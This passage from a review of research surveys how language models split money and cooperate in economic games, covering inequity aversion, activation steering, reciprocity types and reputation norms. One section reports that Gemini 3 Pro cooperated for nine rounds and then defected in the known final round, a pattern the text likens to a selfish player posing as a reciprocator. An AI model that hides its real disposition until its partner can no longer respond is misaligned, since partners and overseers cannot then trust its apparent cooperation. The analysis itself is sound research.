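Several later studies found models generous when they divide the money and undemanding when they receive it. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to models' choices in 56 versions of the ultimatum game and found more guilt and less envy than in people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in Google's Gemma, which accepted any positive offer but had a guilt parameter (β) of about 0.54. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave more than people do in the dictator role. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek accepted smaller offers than people do.

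Unfair treatment of someone else may affect models differently. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the model watches a dictator divide 30 points and can pay up to 9 of its own 10 points to cut the dictator's earnings to zero. The models gave emotion more weight than cost in deciding whether to punish.

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in both roles of the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The third column below gives the lowest share each model said it would accept, averaged over all versions of the game. The last column converts this threshold *t* to α by inverting the formula, which gives α = *t*/(1 − 2*t*).

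| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

GPT-5 mini played almost exactly as the selfish theory predicts. The two smallest models offered well over half, which inequity aversion cannot explain, because such an offer creates inequality in the other direction. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also reports differences between developers, with Anthropic's models offering 40% to 50% and OpenAI's newest models offering less.

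In dictator games, language models usually give away half. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models on ten neutral wordings of the game, repeating each ten times. Most models centred on an even split, and those that departed from it tended to give away more, though Qwen tended to keep more. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 barely deviated from half. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic, and it gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

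*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) also reports near-equal splits in most of the open models tested, but Gemma 3 gave nothing. That is hard to reconcile with a β of 0.54 for Gemma, which predicts a gift of half, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

Cook and colleagues conclude that most models are more averse to inequality than people are. In every model for which they could estimate the guilt and envy weights, except Llama 4 Maverick, both were above 1, while human averages were below 0.5. These estimates deserve caution, because a guilt weight above 1 means that the player would throw away its own money just to shrink its lead. The envy weight has even less evidence behind it, because a dictator never receives a bad offer. Responders' choices measure envy directly, and most of them suggest little envy.

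### When the players are not equal

An even split is an obvious standard when two players divide a windfall, but less so when one of them can make better use of what they share. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested this with Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, where players choose quantities and the total sets the price.

Each agent *i* has a valuation *b* for each unit and chooses a quantity *x*. The price per unit equals the total quantity *X*, so the agent earns *bx* − *xX*, and every unit one agent takes raises the price for all. With two agents and a valuation of 15 each, the equilibrium is 5 units each, and each earns 25. If both limit themselves to 3.75 units, each earns about 28.1. If one agent then switches to its best reply, 5.625 units, it earns 31.6 and its partner earns 21.1, so the game is a social dilemma.

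In one run both agents started at 5 units. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed in the third, and by round five both had reached 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour by adding two terms to each agent's payoff, a weight θ on the partner's payoff and a penalty γ for choosing quantities that differ. In this run, θ rose from 0 to 1.

Yao and colleagues then gave the agents different valuations. When the gap was small, the agents kept choosing equal quantities, and one held back from its best reply to do so. When the gap was large, they abruptly switched to selfish best replies. Yao and colleagues suggest that an agent accepts a lower payoff to match its partner up to some limit, then drops the rule altogether.

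An agent that did not know its partner's valuation assumed it was the same as its own, so equal quantities could reflect that assumption as much as a principle of fairness. The two weights are also hard to estimate, because each round gives only one observed quantity for two unknowns. Yao and colleagues fix one weight and solve for the other.

### Steering fairness from the inside

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers before the model produces an answer. Researchers can steer a model by changing these numbers while it runs, without changing the prompt.

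In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, play the dictator game. It gave away 46.4% of its endowment under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, to find the 2,048 features that best separated the generous prompt from the selfish one. They then ran the generous prompt with some features set to their values under the selfish prompt. Replacing features more active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for features more active in quick judgments.

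Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences into a single vector and added it under a neutral prompt. The effect carried over to other games. In the trust game, an investor decides how much to send to a partner who may send some back. Adding the vector raised investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of the investor's money, and subtracting it lowered investment to 2.8%. The vector also raised contributions in a public goods game. It barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it does not simply push numbers up.

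Steering towards generosity also raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as the responder in an ultimatum game. A responder that had only become kinder would accept less, so the vector seems closer to a standard of fair division than to kindness. But Zhang and colleagues found the vector by comparing prompts that told the model what kind of decision maker to be, so it may represent playing a generous character.

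Cook and colleagues built a similar vector from pairs of prompts that described the model as either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable". Applying it moved several models' dictator offers towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other. Even Gemma 3, which had given nothing, made more equal offers when they applied the vector at extreme strength.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, steered Llama 3.3 70B as a responder, using a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether it would accept an offer. This let them set the acceptance threshold at chosen points from 30% to 60%. Worked examples in the prompt also moved the threshold, from about 10% to 40%, so steering had no large advantage here. Fan and colleagues label accepting a low offer "altruism", but a purely selfish responder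 would also accept, so their measure cannot distinguish altruism from selfishness. Unsteered, the model accepted offers above about 30%. When Araujo and Uhlig asked the same model for the minimum it would accept, its answers averaged 10%, so asking for a minimum and presenting actual offers evidently measure different things.

### Rival explanations

If a model had a stable dislike of inequality, the same pair of weights would describe it in every role and wording. The share it offered would also not depend on the size of the sum, because multiplying both payoffs by ten multiplies U by ten. Cook and colleagues found that the sum made no meaningful difference, but in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, each tenfold increase lowered the small Llama model's offers by about 13 percentage points and raised Gemma's by about 6.

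Models may repeat material about these games from their training data. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons, Phi 4 justified offering 40% by citing game theory on which offers people commonly accept. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected more unfair offers after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do, but the paper notes that the models may have learned this well-known result in training. Aher and colleagues had the same concern and wrote new versions of their other three experiments, but not of the ultimatum game.

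Cook and colleagues tested for imitation by disguising the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader may offer a buyer a discount on a position, and if the buyer refuses, the trader still sells at the full price. As in the original game, the best choice is to give nothing, and the models' offers moved towards zero. Their reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by keeping them from recalling the research. But it also removed the question of fairness, since few people think that a trader owes an institution half of a position.

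Simple copying of human results also doesn't explain what the models give, because human dictators give 28% and most models give about half. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the models' stated reasons that copying plays little or no role in the ultimatum game, but they warn that these reasons may not reflect how a model reached its offer.

**Instructions and roles.** Some models divide money very differently depending on whom they act for. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI at the lowest stakes, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Mistral Small 3.1 suggested giving about 1% when it advised the dictator and about 44% when a similar prompt asked it to be the dictator. An assistant has reason to protect its user's money but has no use for money of its own. Both research teams suspect that training on human feedback makes models too accommodating,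 but neither compared a model before and after that training.

The prompts also helped Yao and colleagues' agents cooperate. When the prompt told an agent to maximise its payoff in the current round only, play settled at the selfish equilibrium. In a second game, agents bid for a shared resource. The prompt explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and advised the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones.

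In Araujo and Uhlig's study, models mentioned fairness mostly as a way to get an offer accepted. Mistral 7B recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to ensure a deal. This is poor strategy, since an even split already satisfies any responder who dislikes inequality.

Strategy should not matter in the dictator game, but some models seemed to misunderstand its rules. Cook and colleagues used a version in which the dictator kept everything if the other player refused the offer. Gemma 3 explained an offer near zero as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing, reasoning that fits the ultimatum game instead.

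Guo's repeated prisoner's dilemma, which used the worked example's payoffs multiplied by 100, shows that strategic cooperation can look like fairness. Cooperation stayed high only when both players had the "fairness concern" prompt, as inequity aversion would predict. Yet in the first four of the five rounds, players cited building a reputation in their reasoning for almost every cooperative choice, and altruism for fewer than 20% of them. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ten-round game. One of their cooperating agents took slightly more than its share in the ninth round and played its selfish best reply in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond.

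## Reciprocity between the same two agents

A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner it will never meet again. If the same two agents meet repeatedly and can see each other's past moves, each can base its cooperation on how the other has behaved. An agent that defects may then lose more in later rounds than it gains now. This conditional cooperation is called direct reciprocity.

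### When repetition makes cooperation pay

The four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In the *CoopEval* game they are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever.

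An agent that defects gains T − R in that round. From the next round on, both players defect, so the agent gets P instead of R and loses R − P in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

T − R ≤ (R − P) · δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. At the 80% chance that Tewolde and colleagues used, an agent facing grim trigger expects 10 points in total if it always cooperates and 7 if it always defects.

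Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is more lenient, so an agent has another way to exploit it. The agent can defect once, cooperate in the next round while tit-for-tat defects, and then return to mutual cooperation. It gains T − R in the first round and loses R − S in the next, so it doesn't benefit if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). Tit-for-tat supports cooperation only if δ meets both conditions.

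| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Where the game appears | Lowest δ with grim trigger | Lowest δ with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | *CoopEval* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Axelrod's tournaments and many later studies | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10, 8, 5, 0 | The GPT-4 experiments below | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | A "harsh" version in the 25-model study below | 0.67 | None is high enough |

The last row is unusual because two players who take turns defecting on each other each average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. The best arrangement for the pair therefore includes defections.

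Meeting these thresholds makes cooperation possible but not certain, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. Between two grim-trigger players, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Between two tit-for-tat players, it leads them to alternate defections, each copying the other's last move, and their average payoff in the *CoopEval* game falls from 2 points to 1.5. A more generous version of tit-for-tat, which sometimes overlooks a defection, ends this cycle.

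### A known last round

If both players know which round is the last, backward induction, or reasoning backwards from that round, leads to defection in every round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the same result for a game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help someone. Making the number of rounds random doesn't prevent this if the players know the maximum, because the same reasoning can start from there.

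The players' knowledge of the game's length matters, and it is easy to get wrong in an experiment. An earlier version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length with a known upper limit, but every game ran for 15 rounds and the prompt contained no information about the length. The models kept cooperating in about 89% to 95% of decisions through round 15. This would contradict the theory if the models had known when the game would end. Since they were not told, it may be equilibrium play, and the corrected paper drops the claim that the models departed from equilibrium.

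Cooperating in a game with a known ending might also make sense for a player who can't treat the last round separately. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes an equilibrium concept in which each player follows grim trigger with the same probability in every round, so a player who defects more in the last round must defect more in all of them. Under this concept, full cooperation is an equilibrium in a game of *H* rounds if (*H* − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, three rounds are enough. The concept is not standard, but it describes an agent that picks one rule for the whole game, as several of the models below seem to do.

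### Measuring reciprocity

Two numbers summarise how an agent responds to its partner: the probability that it cooperates after the partner cooperated in the previous round, and the probability that it cooperates after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat scores 100% and 0%. An agent that always cooperates scores 100% on both, and one that always defects scores 0%. The gap between the two numbers measures how much the agent's choice depends on the partner's last move.

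These numbers make it hard to distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both score 0% after a defection. They differ only when a partner that has defected starts cooperating again, in which case tit-for-tat also cooperates and grim trigger keeps defecting.

An agent's own cooperation can also hide what kind of partner it has. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model plays 30 rounds against a hidden program that always cooperates, always defects, chooses at random, or plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger. As long as the model cooperates, the always-cooperating program, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate too. The model can tell them apart only by defecting, which raises its score against the program that always cooperates but makes grim trigger defect for the rest of the game. Steady cooperation with a cooperative partner may therefore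 come from reciprocity, generosity or a self-interested wish to avoid retaliation.

### Older models: quick to punish, slow to forgive

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models from the same period play games that they knew would last ten rounds. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. A tit-for-tat player would have defected once in response and then gone back to cooperating, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

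This behaviour persisted when the story, the labels, the order of the options and the length of the game changed. Joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in every variant except two that paid in coins. It is less clear whether the behaviour was a mistake, because the program would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, and defecting earned 10 points a round instead of 8. When Akata and colleagues revealed the program's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected from the start, which was the best reply. When they instead pointed out that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, as people do.

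They also had 195 people play GPT-4 in the same game. With some of them, GPT-4 had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. This raised mutual cooperation slightly but left people's scores about the same.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran much longer games of 100 rounds with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. They first asked the models questions about the rules and the history of play, and the models answered most of them with 80% to 100% accuracy. Each opponent cooperated with a fixed probability, from 0 to 1, regardless of what the model did.

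- Llama 3 cooperated in under 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it almost always cooperated too.
- Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, then switched quickly to cooperation between 60% and 70%.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with hostile opponents, and it never reached full cooperation with friendly ones.

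Fontana and colleagues compared these records with a list of standard strategies. Llama 3 matched grim trigger throughout, while the other two models matched it against hostile opponents and matched unconditional cooperation against friendly ones. The match for Llama 3 makes sense because, in a 100-round game against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, a grim-trigger player sees the opponent's first defection after about ten rounds and defects for the remaining 90.

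Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more cooperative than people. But the opponents in their experiment ignored the model's moves, so the model's best reply was to defect in every round, whatever the opponent's cooperation rate. The experiment shows how models react to a partner's record, but it can't show whether they use cooperation to influence a partner, which is what makes reciprocity worthwhile.

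### Twenty-five models

The largest study of reciprocity so far is Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). It covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games test cooperation: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. The prompts for these ten games give the payoffs in words, the full record of earlier rounds, the current round and the total number of rounds, usually ten. The options are labeled with random letters and their order changes from round to round, so a habit of picking the first option can't inflate cooperation.

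The models behaved alike in games of coordination and competition, but their average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The four larger Claude models all fell between 69% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.

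Affonso then sorted the models into types by the two reciprocity measures. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
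| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays a strategy much like tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano barely reacts to its partner, so no partner can draw it into cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which matches no known strategy and would reward partners for defecting.

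The evidence that some models hold grudges is thin. Affonso defines a strict reciprocator as a model that cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. A grudge-holder also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection, which Affonso compares to grim trigger. But exact tit-for-tat never cooperates after a defection either, so it would count as a grudge-holder. Affonso's table lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although its figures also meet the definition of a grudge-holder. The counts are small too, with Gemini 3 Pro cooperating after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179. Detecting a grudge would require looking at rounds in which a partner returned to cooperation after defecting, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4.

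The overall cooperation rates are not strictly comparable, because the models did not face the same partners. The 16 smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed programs, five times per pairing in each game. The nine larger models, including the four most cooperative Claude models, played only the fixed programs, once each. A model that reciprocates cooperates more when its partners do, so its overall rate depends partly on which partners it faced.

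In the published counts, Claude Opus 4.6 made 72% of its decisions after a round in which its partner cooperated, compared with only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. As a rough estimate, if Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus without changing how it responded, its cooperation rate after the first round would rise from about 37% to 51%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from about 31 points to 17. This probably overstates the effect of the partners, since programs such as tit-for-tat cooperate less with Haiku partly because Haiku cooperates less with them. Even so, the two reciprocity measures are a better basis for comparing models than the overall rates.

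Affonso pools all ten cooperation games, including the "harsh" dilemma, in which taking turns defecting beats steady cooperation, and the El Farol bar game, which has no clear cooperative action because players want to go out only if few others do. Pooling may also explain some of Llama's apparent anti-reciprocity. A model that cooperates often in games where partners mostly defect, and rarely in games where they mostly cooperate, can look anti-reciprocal in the pooled data even if it reciprocates within each game.

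Cooperation also changed unevenly between model generations. It fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7%, was well below Gemini 3 Pro. Developers clearly don't hold cooperation constant from one model to the next, and these figures give little basis for predicting how much later models will cooperate.

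### The last round and the chance of another

Affonso's models were told that round ten was the last, so the final rounds show how they treat a partner that can no longer respond. These are the cooperation rates across the ten games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
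| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 57%, almost exactly its rate in round nine, so it seems to have treated the last round like any other. It rarely cooperated with a partner that had just defected, and some of the programs always defect, so it probably cooperated with most of the partners that were still cooperating.

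Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even at the end. Alternatively, they may not apply backward induction to such choices. They are probably capable of it, since the smaller and older GPT-4.1 recognized the advantage of defecting in round ten, but the experiment was not designed to settle the question.

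Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles one that David Kreps and colleagues predicted in 1982. In their theory, a selfish player that thinks its partner might be a committed reciprocator gains by behaving like one until close to the end. Against a program that plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns the most points. Gemini's high cooperation rate would therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in any deal whose end it can foresee.

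Weaker models mostly show neither pattern. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), smaller models gave the same response regardless of the game's length. A larger model changed its play according to the type of ending in the prompt but did not defect more in the last round. The paper concludes that this model recalled a strategy associated with that type of game instead of reasoning backwards. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round either.

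The theory also predicts that cooperation should depend on δ, the chance of another round. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) calls this chance the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games, but reports earlier studies in which language models, including GPT-4, hardly responded to it. Such models may cooperate often, but not for the reason that makes cooperation rational for a selfish player. Tewolde and colleagues found that more recent models do respond to repetition itself. However, they compared no later rounds with an 80% chance of another, which doesn't show whether the models would respond to a fall from 80% to 40%, below the threshold for their game.

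Changing the partner after every round is another way to remove the incentive. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared open models with people, with and without this change. When partners changed, people cooperated in 28.5% of decisions on average, while several of the models exceeded 80%, even though they had been told in the prompt that partners would change. Cooperation at that level can't be reciprocity, since the agent would not meet the same partner again.

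### Generous and extortionate partners

Real partners are seldom as simple as tit-for-tat, and some are skilled at taking more than their share. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two scores by choosing each move with probabilities that depend only on the previous round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of social behaviour, used four such strategies from a 2014 experiment on people. Two were extortionate and two generous, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

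The stronger extortioner opens with a defection. After that, it cooperates 69% of the time if both players cooperated in the previous round, 54% of the time if it defected and the agent cooperated, and never if the agent defected. The stronger generous program always cooperates after the agent has cooperated, and sometimes cooperates after the agent has defected.

Each game lasted 30 rounds, with 50 games for each program. Jung and colleagues use two measures. The first is the cooperation rate with generous programs minus the rate with extortionate ones. The second is the cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus the rate after the agent cooperated and its partner defected, which measures how sharply the agent reacts to a betrayal. Both range from −1 to 1.

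| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Jung and colleagues describe the two models without reasoning as passively compliant and easy to exploit. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners. Except for Olmo, the reasoning models adapted more, but their games with extortioners ended close to mutual defection.

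Qwen's written reasoning shows one cause of its defections. In one game it estimated that the partner cooperated half the time, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points in the next round and cooperating 1.5, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it assumes that the partner's chance of cooperating is fixed, so it leaves out the effect of a defection on the partner's later moves.

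Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the models that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen's difference between partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80, and its cooperation with generous programs became high and steady. The sentence had almost no effect on Llama. The paper's summary compares the 0.80 with 0.29, the average for all three reasoning models, which makes the effect look nearly twice as large as it was for Qwen.

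An agent that follows its instruction to maximise its total points would score near zero on the first measure, because it should cooperate with both the stronger extortioner and the stronger generous program almost to the end. Against the extortioner, always cooperating earns about 1.9 points per round in the long run, while always defecting earns only 1. The extortioner earns 3.7 against an agent that always cooperates. Against the generous program, always cooperating earns 3 points and always defecting about 2.2.

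Qwen lost points by refusing to cooperate with extortioners, much as a responder in the ultimatum game loses money by turning down a low offer. Refusing may still be the better trait in an agent that meets many partners, because extortion no longer benefits the extortioner once its targets refuse. But the measure gives higher scores for refusal, so Llama's low score doesn't show that complying hurt its own earnings.

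### Longer records

Reciprocity requires some memory of the partner, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record often reduces cooperation. They ran seven open models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. Each model played copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The prompt told the agents about this chance and asked them to aim for long-term rewards. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

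Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives some of the cooperation rates.

| Game and model | No record | Last 2 rounds | Last 10 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
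| Public goods, Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |

A short record of past rounds raised cooperation nearly everywhere, as the theory predicts, since agents that can't see the past can't reciprocate. Cooperation fell when the record went beyond a few rounds, but in the two-player prisoner's dilemma it fell for only two of the seven models, steeply for GPT-OSS-20B and from 96.9% to 85.3% for Mistral 7B. The other five almost always cooperated at every record length above zero, so their records contained almost no defections to react to.

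Liu and colleagues propose that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the record for dozens of rounds and provokes more retaliation. When the record covers only two rounds, an old defection soon drops out of it, and the agents can start afresh if they stop retaliating. Four other tests are relevant to this explanation.

**Changing the record.** In the trust game with an 80-round record, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The prompt stayed the same length, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, though less when more real rounds remained. This is the clearest of the four results. The models were reacting to the recorded defections, not simply confused by long prompts.

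Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80. The agent that saw 80 cooperated less than its partner, by 28 percentage points with Llama 4 Scout.

As the record of past rounds grew, the models' reasoning contained fewer words about trust and lasting cooperation, but not many more about betrayal and risk. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round record, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. They selected the samples for their style of reasoning, not for the choice the model made, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate as much as to think ahead. Liu and colleagues say they reduced this possibility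 but did not eliminate it.

Cooperation usually held up better when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Given an 80-round record, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. Reasoning lowered this model's cooperation more in this game than in any other, so the typical effect is smaller. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning often lists past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

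Llama 3.3 70B's reciprocity also depended heavily on the set-up. The model cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma here, but in only a fifth of decisions in Affonso's ten games. In those games, the ending was known, the prompt did not ask for long-term rewards, and most partners were other models.

A long record can lead a model to cooperate when it should defect. When Fontana and colleagues gave Llama 2 the full history of a game against a program that always defected, it stopped cooperating within about ten rounds, then gradually resumed and was cooperating fully after round 50. When given only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting, which was the right response.

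## Reputation among strangers

Direct reciprocity requires the same two agents to meet again, which may never happen in a large population. Cooperation can still benefit an agent if others find out how it behaved and treat it accordingly. Helping someone because of how they have treated others is called indirect reciprocity, and people do it in laboratory experiments.

### The donor game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. In each round, the agents form random pairs of one donor and one recipient. The donor can give up an amount *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*, or it can refuse. The recipient makes no decision. In the best-known version for language models, the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so *b* is 2*c*. Because *b* is larger than *c*, the game is a social dilemma.

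In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple form of reputation, the image score. An agent's score rises when it gives and falls when it refuses, and donors help only recipients with a high enough score. Suppose that a donor knows the recipient's score with probability *q*, and helps if it doesn't know. An agent that never gives saves *c* each time it is the donor, but each time it is the recipient it loses *b* with probability *q*. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

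*qb* > *c*.

If the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, donors must know the score more than half the time.

### Why an image score is not enough

Some agents help everyone, whatever the recipient's score. Game theorists call them second-order free-riders, because they benefit when others refuse defectors but never refuse anyone themselves. While nobody defects, they get the same payoff as donors who check scores, so their number can grow by chance. If a share *u* of the population helps everyone, only the rest can refuse a defector, and the condition becomes (1 − *u*)*qb* > *c*. With *b* = 2*c* and every score known, defecting gives a higher payoff than checking scores once more than half of the agents help everyone.

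Image scoring also penalizes donors that refuse to help defectors. They lose as much score as donors that refuse to help generous agents, so later donors may refuse to help them too.

Justified punishment removes this penalty. The norm requires a donor with a good reputation to refuse a recipient with a bad one, and the donor's reputation stays good when it does. Where every reputation is either good or bad, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight kinds of norm that keep cooperation stable, and all eight include justified punishment. Observers then need second-order information, meaning they must know what the recipient had done as well as what the donor did.

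In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) calculated how much cooperation four well-known norms for assigning reputations support. Their mathematical model has 100 individuals who always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation, and who tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs. Help is worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gives up, and everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. Under all four norms, helping a recipient with a good reputation is good and refusing one is bad, so the norms differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation.

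| Norm | Helping a bad recipient is | Refusing a bad recipient is | Share of encounters with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |

The ranking of the norms depends on observers agreeing about reputations. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about any donor who refuses that recipient, so one disagreement leads to more. When individuals in the model kept private opinions, a norm close to stern judging supported almost no cooperation. A norm close to image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, kept cooperation at a moderate level.

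### Ten generations of donors

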